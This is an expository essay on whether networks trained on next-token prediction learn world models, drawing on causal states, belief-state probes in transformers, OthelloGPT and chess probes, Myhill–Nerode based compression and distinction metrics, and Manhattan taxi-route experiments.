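The optimal predictor of the factory log must count the days without a replacement, but it need not represent wear. Another factory might have parts that never wear out. After n days without a replacement, its manager replaces the part with probability n/(2(n + 1)), and the clerk writes 0 for a replacement and 1 otherwise. This factory's log has exactly the same probabilities as the first one's.

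If a mechanic secretly put in a sound part every night, the breakdowns in the first factory would stop, while the lottery in the second would continue as before. Logs recorded without this change don't show which factory produced them, however well a model predicts them.

The predictor's memory doesn't settle the matter either. The count n determines the belief n/(n + 1), and the belief determines the count, so a predictor that estimates wear distinguishes exactly the same pasts as one that counts days. The log's epsilon-machine is a counter with a different probability of a 0 at each count. It resembles the lottery more closely than it resembles wear, even if the log came from the first factory.

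Travers and Crutchfield give a simpler pair of machines. One has four hidden states and the other has two, but both output a 1 at every other position and a random digit in between. The four states form two pairs, and the states within each pair have identical futures, so an optimal predictor can ignore the difference between them. Travers and Crutchfield add that any process generated by one hidden Markov model is also generated by infinitely many others. A finite model is unique only if we require it to be unifilar and to have no two states with the same future, and real mechanisms need not meet either condition.

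*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* nevertheless describes the epsilon-machine as a process's effective theory, or its equations of motion. This is reasonable if "process" means the sequence of tokens, but misleading if it means whatever produced them, and the name "causal state" encourages the second reading. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causality in an extremely weak sense, close to Hume's idea that one kind of event regularly follows another. Shalizi and Shalizi doubt that the states are causal in a stronger sense and keep the name partly because the alternatives are more awkward. *Causal blankets* (2020) shows that causal states are guaranteed to support conclusions about what would have happened otherwise when the observer sees the whole system. That guarantee does not cover a reader of the factory log, who sees only one consequence of the part's condition.

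The epsilon-machine can be learned from data. Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm starts with a single state and adds states whenever a statistical test finds pasts with different next-token probabilities. It then splits states until each token leads from each state to exactly one next state. They proved that the algorithm converges on the correct causal states if there are finitely many of them, the probabilities of the future given the past don't change over time, and each state can be reached by some finite string of tokens. The algorithm needs no assumptions about the mechanism that generated the tokens, and for the same reason it can't identify that mechanism.

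### What an optimal predictor of text must retain

In some cases the causal states are the same as the world states people have in mind. Suppose both players in Vafa and colleagues' cumulative Connect-4, played on the usual six-row grid, choose at random among the columns that aren't full. There are about 10³¹ complete games, but the probabilities of future moves depend only on the number of pieces in each of the seven columns, and there are only 823,543 combinations of these counts. No two combinations give the same probabilities, because they leave a different number of moves in at least one column. An optimal recurrent predictor of these move lists must therefore carry information that determines all seven counts.

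Shai and colleagues suggest that the same holds for games such as Othello and chess, because each board position determines the distribution of future moves. This is true only if the players choose their moves based on the position alone. People also have habits and levels of skill, which their earlier moves reveal. Two chess games can reach the same position, one through sound play and the other through blunders by both sides, and the players in the second game are more likely to blunder again. An optimal predictor of human games therefore has to keep track of the players' skill and habits as well as the position.

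In ordinary text, what an optimal predictor must track differs even more from the state of the world. Two recipes may describe the same cake, one in British spelling and one in American. Later words such as "flavour" have different probabilities in each, so the recipes belong to different causal states. Conversely, a predictor can ignore any fact about the kitchen that has no effect on the words.

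The theorem thus requires an optimal predictor to keep whatever makes a difference to later text, and nothing else. For human writing, this may be nearly everything in the prefix. A writer can always quote an earlier sentence word for word, so a sentence is more likely to appear later if it is already in the prefix. Two different prefixes will therefore rarely give exactly the same probability to every continuation. The exact causal states of human text may be almost as numerous as the prefixes, in which case the minimal sufficient statistic is little more compact than the text.

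This makes the theorem less informative about human text, the case that matters most to the argument. In Connect-4 with random play, optimal prediction requires a predictor to preserve a compact description of the board. With human text, it requires the predictor to preserve nearly everything in the prefix, which it can do by storing a copy without any analysis. Pressure to form a compact summary of characters, places and events would have to come from limited memory, which forces a predictor to drop the distinctions that save the fewest bits. Whether a character is alive affects many later sentences, so remembering it probably saves more bits than remembering the exact wording of the sentence that reported her death. But the same criterion may also lead the predictor to keep the author's spelling and drop a fact about the world that would matter only once.

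## What is found inside networks trained to predict

The theorem about causal states doesn't show whether ordinary training leads a network to keep the information that optimal prediction requires. To find out, researchers examine a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. In a transformer, they usually examine the *residual stream*, which holds a list of numbers for each token position. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them.

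### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a network's activations by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results plus a constant. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the right answer, then test the probe on other examples. A common score is R², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

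Because a linear probe is so simple, a good score can mean that the network has already done most of the computation. For example, a linear probe on two random bits can recover either one, but it can't predict whether they differ. Its best estimate is one half in all four cases, so its R² is 0. If a linear probe on the network's activations can predict whether the bits differ, the network must have combined them when computing those activations.

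A probe may find information that the network's later layers ignore. Researchers use interventions to test whether the network relies on the information. They change the activations that the probe reads and check whether the output changes as expected.

A probe's success may also have nothing to do with training. A network with random weights mixes its inputs in many ways, and a probe may be able to predict a property from some of those mixtures. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports results from the same probes on a trained and an untrained network for designing molecules. The untrained network's scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's for every property. For drug-likeness, the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586.

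### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models, for which they could calculate the optimal belief state after any prefix. They then fitted linear probes to predict these belief states from the transformers' activations.

One source was the Mess3 process, in which each of three hidden states favors a different token. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible prefixes form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The network's residual stream had 64 numbers per position, and the probe found a plane in this 64-dimensional space where the activations formed almost the same fractal.

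A regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce any shape. To check this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs, pairing each activation with the belief for a different prefix. The targets still formed the fractal, but the probe now placed every point near the center of the triangle. They also fitted the probe on 20 percent of the inputs and got a similar error on the other 80 percent. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

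The Random-Random-XOR process tests whether a network represents more than its next prediction, which Mess3 can't do because a linear formula converts each of its beliefs into next-token probabilities and back. The process repeatedly outputs two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. The measured distances matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but those between next-token distributions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that it would need only for later tokens.

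For this process, the probe could recover the whole belief state only from the activations of all layers together, not from any single layer, which the paper's hypothesis about transformers allows. The paper also mentions a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore does not require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one.

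Abdullah X (2026) added the comparison with untrained networks in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. He trained transformers on processes with four hidden states until their loss was within about 0.03 bits per token of the optimum. He then fitted the same kind of probe to the trained networks, to untrained ones, and to the last four tokens themselves. The table gives the divergence of the probes' estimates from the true beliefs, so lower numbers are better.

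| How clearly tokens reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probes on the trained networks had R² values between 0.78 and 0.93, which are less impressive when compared with the other two columns. In these processes, a few recent tokens nearly determine the belief, so a probe can recover it from any network that preserves those tokens. A high R² alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to track beliefs, though this doesn't overturn the Random-Random-XOR result.

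### How a transformer updates its beliefs

Better evidence comes from working out how a network computes the beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, while a transformer processes all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference.

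They found that attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier positions, adds up separate corrections. Each token contributes the change in belief that it would cause on its own, and this contribution shrinks by a fixed factor with every step. In one of their settings, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and outputs its favored token with probability 0.6, which gives a factor of 0.55. A single A then raises the belief in the state that favors A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. One step later that correction has shrunk to 0.147. For longer prefixes, the sum of corrections departs from Bayes' rule:

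| Prefix | Belief by adding corrections | Belief by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| AB | 0.347 | 0.316 |
| AAAAA | 0.896 | 0.815 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence. The rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then transforms the sum into approximately the correct beliefs.

The theory also predicts when a network will fail. If the hidden state changes very often, the factor becomes negative and the corrections have to alternate in sign. A single attention head can't produce this alternation because its weights are never negative. As predicted, networks with one head did worse on such processes and a second head solved the problem, which is evidence that the probe's fit to the activations was not a coincidence.

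### Several hidden processes at once

Text usually depends on many hidden variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations. If the network had tracked the combinations, it would have needed 135 dimensions to account for the same share.

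Replacing some tokens with random ones makes the optimal beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. Networks trained on this noisy data still began with about 10 dimensions and added more only later in training, even though tracking the processes separately made their predictions worse. This is evidence of an inductive bias toward treating a source as separate parts. However, each belief in these experiments corresponds to one next-token distribution. When the processes are independent, the logarithm of a merged token's probability is also a sum of five terms, one per process, which alone favors keeping the parts separate.

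In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied interacting agents, which are machines that take each other's output as input. They replaced a transformer's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This moved the transformer's predictions about 98 percent of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief, but the method did not work for every process they tried.

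They also proved that any process with two streams of output can be generated by two agents interacting in this way. Finding two agents inside a network therefore doesn't show that two agents produced the data. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that networks represent the belief states of the most compact model of their data, including for a process whose smallest generator is a quantum system. Training seems to favor compact models, and the most compact model need not be the mechanism that produced the data.

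### Language models and natural-looking text

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models trained largely on human text. The researchers prompted them with strings of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ...") generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

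The best probe for each combination of model and process had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations revealed more about the beliefs than the true next-token probabilities could. When the researchers inserted a different belief into the activations, the models' predictions generally shifted toward what that belief implies, while inserting a random belief had no such effect.

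But the probes also did surprisingly well on strings of independent random letters, which have no hidden state to track. In three of four representative processes, they still recovered much of the belief that the hidden Markov model would have implied for those letters. Part of the high R² therefore comes from the networks keeping a general record of recent letters. The strongest results are the interventions and the gap between the real and random strings, which roughly matched the theory. Even these leave open whether the networks use the beliefs for anything beyond predicting the next token. The researchers had also selected processes that the networks could predict well.

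*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary documents while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions formed a ring, and each step had a 5 percent chance of moving to a neighboring one. He then trained a smaller model, with 110 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens of this text. Because he knew the hidden variable and how it affected the writer, he could calculate the optimal belief about it.

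| | R² for the optimal belief | Correct guesses of the current direction |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on text with the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Model trained on text with random jumps between directions | 0.41 | 52% |
| Optimal observer | 1 | 76% |

The second model is the right comparison because it had learned to recognize the eight directions but had no ring to learn. The gap of 0.08 probably comes from knowing which directions can follow which. Before the first switch in each document, where that knowledge is useless, the two models did equally well. Jerpelea also averaged the first model's activations for each direction and found that, of all 2,520 possible orders of the eight averages on a ring, the true order fitted best. The experiment shows a network learning some of a hidden variable's dynamics from natural-looking text, although the variable is a changing influence on the writer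 rather than a fact about the world the text describes.

### Othello and chess

Research on board games began earlier and looked for something closer to a world state. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and those discs change color. One move can therefore change many squares, but the move list records only where the new disc was placed.

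In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, on lists of random legal moves in the game Othello. Over 99 percent of the moves it predicted were legal. According to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), linear probes trained to tell whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, while probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time.

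Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found why linear probes had trouble recovering a disc's color. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Its color depends on both this and whose turn it is, so recovering the color is like telling whether two bits differ, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were more than 99 percent accurate from the end of layer four onward.

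Both groups also edited the board recorded in the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to match, so the board record affects the output in these networks. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports that simple edits almost always led the network to predict only moves that were legal on the edited board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

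Adam Karvonen extended this work to chess in 2024. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites his study among those that used linear probes to recover the board from a model's activations. It also reports that editing the board recorded in those activations can change a model's next move.

Finding a record of the board in the network doesn't explain how the network computes it. The rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board and in all eight directions, but *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network has many separate rules for particular places. For example, one neuron, a single unit of the network, responds if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses only such rules, but they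 could not exclude a more general method alongside them.

Singh and colleagues found that short decision trees based on the board accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer five. For each square, they switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal. Outside the center of the board, the move's probability fell by at least 90 percent in 34 percent of the positions with that pattern, but in only 8 percent of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. These neurons therefore have specific effects, but other parts of the network must contribute too.

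Under the three meanings of "world model", OthelloGPT has an accurate record of the state, but its version of the mechanism is at least partly a collection of special cases. This may be close to the best such a network can do, as a commenter on Lin and colleagues' post suggests. With eight layers, it can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time. But special cases can leave gaps where a single general rule would not. Cao and colleagues found that the probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to about 7 percent by move 58. Incomplete rules have more chances to miss a change of color in a long game, although they did not trace the errors to this cause.

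### From small sources to human text

These experiments work because the researchers can calculate the optimal belief state. No one can do that for a newspaper article, so researchers probing a network on ordinary text can only look for variables that someone has thought of and labeled. Finding one of them doesn't show that the network tracks everything else an optimal predictor would need.

The small sources also make the hidden state unusually easy to learn. In Othello with random play, the board determines the probability of every move, so training rewards the network for tracking the board on almost every token in millions of games. Jerpelea's planted variable provided only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence per token, and the network's record of it was much less accurate. Many facts about the world affect text far more rarely. The experiments give good reason to expect a network to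 record a state that affects most tokens, but little reason to expect it to record a fact that matters once in 10,000 tokens.

Limited space is another constraint. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models Balcells and colleagues tested, has 4,096 numbers per position in its residual stream. Tracking every combination of just ten hidden variables with three values each would take 59,048 dimensions, while tracking the variables separately would take 20. A bias toward separate tracking could therefore help a language model represent a complicated situation, but the model would lose some of the connections between the variables. In a detective novel, for example, whether the butler is guilty may depend on where the gardener was that night, and a network that tracked the two men only separately would lose that connection.

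## The Myhill–Nerode theorem as a test of the world a model implies

Probes examine a network's activations, but another kind of test uses only its outputs. It compares the continuations the network allows after different prefixes. Two move lists that lead to the same board should allow the same continuations, while two that lead to different boards should differ in at least one. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem in the late 1950s that makes this precise, and Vafa and colleagues based two metrics on it.

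### Automata and the theorem

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states, including a start state. From each state, each token leads to exactly one next state. Vafa and colleagues consider DFAs with a single reject state that no token leads out of. A sequence is valid if it does not lead from the start state to the reject state, so adding tokens to an invalid sequence cannot make it valid.

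In one example, a walker starts in cell 1 of a corridor with five cells, numbered from left to right. The tokens are "left", "stay" and "right", and a step through either end wall is invalid. The DFA has six states, one for each cell plus the reject state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 100-token random walks in corridors like this one, with two to five cells.

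Two prefixes are Myhill–Nerode equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. For example, "right" and "right stay" are equivalent because both leave the walker in cell 2. The theorem states that a DFA for a given set of valid sequences exists if and only if the prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such DFA has one state per class, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. The main part of the proof has two steps:

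1. Suppose a DFA exists. Any two prefixes that lead to the same state have the same valid continuations, because what can follow depends only on the state. There are therefore at most as many classes as states.
2. Suppose there are finitely many classes, and make each class a state. Two equivalent prefixes remain equivalent when the same token follows both. Otherwise some continuation would separate the longer prefixes, and that token plus the continuation would separate the original ones. Each token therefore leads from each class to exactly one class, as a DFA requires. By step 1, no DFA for these sequences has fewer states.

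It follows that for any two states of the smallest DFA, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. In the corridor, four short continuations are enough to separate all five cells:

| Cell | Is "left" valid? | Is "right" valid? | Is "left left" valid? | Is "right right" valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
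| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no |

Cells 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next tokens. Only longer continuations separate them, such as "left left" for cells 2 and 3 and "right right" for cells 3 and 4. Vafa, Chang and colleagues use the term "next-token coarsening" for a grouping that merges all states with the same valid next tokens. Here it leaves three groups: cell 1, cells 2 to 4, and cell 5.

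Longer corridors need longer tests. With 101 cells, the shortest continuation that separates cell 50 from cell 51 is "left" fifty times in a row.

### The exact case

As with Connect-4, a predictor *recovers* a DFA if, after every valid prefix, it gives positive probability to exactly the valid continuations. Vafa and colleagues also define *exact next-token prediction*, which requires only that, after every valid prefix, the predictor gives positive probability to exactly the valid next tokens. Their Proposition 2.3 states that the two conditions are equivalent.

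Recovery implies exact next-token prediction because a single token is also a continuation. The converse holds because a predictor can generate a sequence if and only if it gives each token in turn a positive probability, and a sequence is valid if and only if each token in turn is valid. A predictor that is right about every token after every valid prefix is therefore right about every sequence.

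The corridor shows why looking one token ahead is enough. A predictor can give the same next-token probabilities in cells 2 and 3. But if the walker then steps left, an exact predictor must rule out another "left" in one case and allow it in the other. To do this, it must use, at that point, information that distinguishes the two cells.

Proposition 2.3 implies that optimal prediction requires a world model, as far as valid continuations are concerned. Suppose a source gives every valid token positive probability after every valid prefix, as in Connect-4 with random play. An optimal predictor then gives positive probability to exactly the valid tokens, so it recovers the DFA.

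The concession applies only if having a world model means producing correct continuations, which a giant lookup table could also do. The proposition also requires correct predictions after *every* valid prefix. A predictor can be optimal for a source that never produces certain valid moves and still fail this requirement.

### Why almost exact is not enough

A predictor can be right about nearly every next token and still be very far from recovering the DFA. Vafa and colleagues show this with cumulative Connect-4 on a grid of 1,000 rows. Their predictor gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 after every prefix, using no information about the board.

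A move is illegal only if its column is full. Each column can hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, so the share of states in which none of the seven columns is full is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3 percent. In those states, the uniform guesser allows exactly the valid next tokens.

This figure counts every state equally, but actual games always end with full columns. If the players choose at random among the columns that aren't full, about 98.5 percent of the guesser's moves are legal over a whole game, and its average log loss is about 0.03 bits per move above the minimum. But if the guesser generated complete games of 7,000 moves, only about one in 94 billion would be legal.

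With six rows, about 81 percent of its moves would be legal. A predictor can therefore get a high next-token score because the state rarely matters for the next move, even if it tracks the state poorly.

Researchers often test networks by checking whether the most likely next token is valid. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that every network it compared on street directions scored 100 percent on this test, and calls next-token accuracy "a limited diagnostic".

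Training data that lists every valid next token may not help a learner much either. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) studied learners that receive valid sequences and, for each prefix, a list of the tokens that can still lead to a valid sequence. They proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, learning DFAs from such data remains computationally hard. In the problems they construct for the proof, almost all of these lists are uninformative. So although exact next-token prediction determines the DFA, a learner may have no practical way to predict that accurately.

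### Interior and boundary

Vafa and colleagues compare the continuations of two states, q₁ and q₂, to find the errors that next-token tests miss. The *interior* is the set of sequences that are valid from both states. The *boundary* is the set of sequences that are valid from both states until the last token, which is valid only from q₁.

For cells 3 and 4 in that order, the boundary includes "right right", "stay right right" and "right stay right". It does not include "right right left", because the first two tokens already separate the cells. In the opposite order, the shortest sequence in the boundary is "left left left", which is valid from cell 4 but not from cell 3.

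A predictor that merges two states makes no errors as long as the continuation stays in their interior, and interiors can be very large. On the Connect-4 grid with 1,000 rows, any two boards with fewer than 500 disks in every column have the same valid continuations for at least the next 500 moves. In another example from Vafa and colleagues, two boards allow the same next moves, and the sequences in their boundary range from four to 30 moves.

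### The compression and distinction metrics

A predictor has a boundary of its own between any two prefixes s₁ and s₂. It consists of the sequences that the predictor accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, and that it accepts after both until the last token. Vafa and colleagues compare this boundary with the true boundary between the states q₁ and q₂ to which the prefixes lead:

- **Boundary recall** is the share of the true boundary that the predictor accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
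- **Boundary precision** is the share of the predictor's boundary that is valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂.

Neither measure depends on the size of the interior. The *distinction metric* computes both measures for randomly chosen pairs of different states, using one prefix leading to each state, and averages the results.

The *compression metric* uses two different prefixes that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined and every sequence in the predictor's boundary is an error. Precision is 1 if the predictor's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The metric averages this precision over many states.

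The uniform guesser for Connect-4 shows why both metrics are necessary. It makes the same prediction after every prefix, so its compression score is perfect. But it never distinguishes two different boards, so its distinction recall is 0.

Applying the metrics to a real network requires two approximations. Networks usually give every token a nonzero probability, so they would accept every sequence under the original definition. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a sequence as accepted only if each token's probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.01.

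The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with length, so nobody can list a network's whole boundary. For the compression metric, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one prefix in a pair and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A single rejection gives the pair a score of 0. Sampling can miss errors but can't produce false ones, so it tends to make the compression score too high.

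### A faulty predictor of the corridor

Suppose a predictor of the five-cell corridor tracks the walker's position by storing a cell number. The number starts at 1, rises by one for each "right" and falls by one for each "left". The predictor's only fault is that if the first token is "stay", it counts that token as a step to the right, so its number is one too high from then on.

The predictor allows "left" if its number is above 1 and "right" if its number is below 5. It always allows "stay", and it gives all allowed tokens equal probability.

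The predictions are exact for walks that begin with "right". For walks that begin with "stay", they are exact in cells 2, 3 and 5, but the predictor allows an invalid "left" in cell 1 and rules out a valid "right" in cell 4.

These errors barely affect the rate of legal guesses. In long random walks, the walker spends 2/13 of the time in cell 1. Half the walks begin with "stay", and in those walks a third of the guesses in cell 1 are "left", which is illegal there. So 1 guess in 39 is illegal, which gives a score of 97.4 percent. The error in cell 4 doesn't lower this score, because leaving out a valid move doesn't produce an illegal guess.

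The compression metric gives a different result. The prefixes "right right" and "stay right right" both lead to cell 3, but the predictor's number is 3 after one and 4 after the other. It accepts the continuation "right right" only when its number is 3, so this pair scores 0. In every cell, a pair scores 0 if one prefix begins with "right" and the other with "stay", and 1 if both begin with the same token, because the numbers then agree. Each beginning is equally likely, so the compression precision is 0.5.

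For the distinction metric, take one prefix that leads to cell 3 and one that leads to cell 4. The four combinations of first tokens give these results:

| First token of the prefix to cell 3 | First token of the prefix to cell 4 | Predictor's numbers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| right | stay | 3 and 5 | 1 | 0 |
| stay | right | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
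| stay | stay | 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| average | | | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the numbers 3 and 5, the predictor correctly accepts "right right" from cell 3 and rejects it from cell 4, so recall is 1. But it rejects the sequence from cell 4 because it rules out the first "right", which is valid there. As a result, none of the sequences in the predictor's own boundary separate the two cells, and precision is 0.

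When both numbers are 4, the predictor treats the cells alike and its boundary is empty. The table lists this as a precision of 0. When the numbers are 4 and 5, the predictor rejects "right right" from both cells.

The walker can stay in place any number of times, so the true boundary is infinite and the calculation needs a limit on sequence length. Any limit of two or more tokens gives the same results. The full metric would repeat this calculation for the other pairs of cells.

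These low scores show that the predictor's outputs don't fit one consistent corridor, but the predictor still keeps a cell number and updates it correctly after the first token. A network with no map could get similar scores, so finding out what went wrong requires looking inside the network or examining the individual errors.

### Valid continuations and their probabilities

The metrics test which continuations a predictor allows, while log loss also depends on how likely it makes them. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends Myhill–Nerode equivalence to cover both. Given a rule for when two next-token distributions count as equal, two prefixes are equivalent if their next-token distributions are equal and remain equal whenever the same continuation is added to both.

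A rule that requires two distributions to have only the same possible tokens gives equivalence by validity, while one that also requires the same probabilities gives equivalence by probability, whose classes are the causal states. *A Hilbert Space of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (2018) defines causal states through a "probabilistic Nerode equivalence". Rules in between might round the probabilities or compare only the most likely tokens. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) requires any such rule to separate distributions with different possible tokens, so all prefixes in a class have the same valid next tokens.

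Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states as the limit of a series of ever finer groupings of pasts. The first grouping puts pasts together if they give the same probabilities for the next token, the second if they give the same probabilities for the next two tokens, and so on. For a random walk in the corridor, the first grouping has three groups, and the second separates all five cells. The causal states of this source are therefore the same as the validity classes.

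If the walker tends to repeat its last token, the causal states are finer than the cells. Suppose it repeats that token with probability 0.99 whenever that is valid, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other valid tokens. The valid continuations still depend only on the cell, but their probabilities also depend on the last token. After the first step, this source has 13 causal states for its five cells.

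Causal states can also be coarser than validity classes if a source avoids some valid moves. For example, suppose a walker always stops for good after a few steps. Once it has stopped, an optimal predictor can ignore which cell the walker is in. "Left left" would still be valid from cell 3 and invalid from cell 2, but the source never produces it after the walker stops.

Two models can assign nearly equal probabilities and still group prefixes very differently. In an example from Carrasco and colleagues, texts consist of the letter "a" repeated until an end marker. One model assigns probability 0.5 to another "a" after every prefix, so all prefixes are equivalent. The other assigns 0.4 after prefixes of certain lengths and 0.6 after all others. If the gaps between those lengths keep growing, as in 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, the second model has infinitely many classes. Yet if texts come from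 the second model, the first model's loss is only about 0.029 bits per token above the optimum.

The difference between validity and probability also affects the threshold of 0.01. In the corridor with the habitual walker, the prefix "right right" and a prefix of four rights followed by two lefts both lead to cell 3. The walker turns back in the middle cells with a probability of only 0.005, so an optimal predictor accepts only "right" as the next token after the first prefix and only "left" after the second. It scores 0 on compression for this pair even though its probabilities are exactly correct.

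A threshold of 0.001 would solve the problem for this predictor. But a trained network may also give invalid tokens a probability slightly above 0.001, and this threshold would accept them. Vafa and colleagues found that changing the threshold trades precision against recall, so they repeated their tests at several values. They also tried other rules, including one that accepts only a network's highest-ranked tokens.

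## What the tests found on street maps, Othello and logic puzzles

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied the compression and distinction metrics to networks trained on taxi routes, to two versions of OthelloGPT, and to eight large language models. Most models did well on simpler tests but badly on the new metrics.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is the stretch between two neighboring intersections. A route is a sequence of tokens that begins with the origin and the destination, continues with a compass direction for each move, and closes with an end token. The researchers generated routes in three ways:

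- Shortest paths connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. There were 2.9 million of these routes, or 120 million tokens.
- Noisy shortest paths connect such points after random increases in the length of each street, which imitate traffic. There were 31 million, or 1.7 billion tokens.
- Random walks start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. There were 91 million, or 4.7 billion tokens.

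The shortest-path network had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. Given new pairs of origin and destination, the three networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time. The shortest-path network found the shortest path in 97 percent of cases.

The state that the metrics use combines the current intersection with the destination, because the end token is valid only at the destination.

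| Training routes | Top prediction is valid | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

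The values of 1.00 in the first column are due to rounding, since every network made some invalid predictions.

Both networks trained on shortest paths did badly on both metrics. They rarely accepted the same continuations after two routes to the same state, and they missed most of the continuations that distinguish different states. The training data may partly explain these results, because even an ideal predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to many legal turns.

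The random-walk network separated different states almost perfectly, but half of its pairs of equivalent routes failed the compression test. That test is strict because one rejected token in any of the 30 sampled continuations fails the pair. If the continuations average 60 moves, each pair has to pass 1,800 checks. A network with an independent 99.96 percent chance of passing each check would score 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, the random-walk network scored 1.00.

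### Drawing the map that the routes imply

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. Their algorithm starts with the intersections in their true positions and no streets. It then follows each route move by move:

1. If the true map has a street in the direction of the move, the algorithm adds that street.
2. If it has none, the algorithm adds a false street to some intersection within half a mile. It picks the one that makes as many of the following moves as possible work.
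3. Each intersection can have only one outgoing street in each direction and four in total. If a route can't fit within these limits, the algorithm gives up on it.

The researchers ran the algorithm on 6,400 routes that the random-walk network generated between random pairs of points. The resulting map had many false streets, including some labeled northwest that left the intersection facing east and others that would need flyovers. Even with the false streets, the algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the routes onto the map.

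The researchers also tested whether the network had the right map and the drawing was messy only because it occasionally wrote down a wrong direction. As a control, they took valid routes and changed a random move in some of them, so that the share of invalid routes matched the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that occasional wrong directions did not explain the network's messy drawing.

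The control rules out random errors, but the network could still have the right map and sometimes represent its current location incorrectly, since it would then make moves that fit some other intersection.

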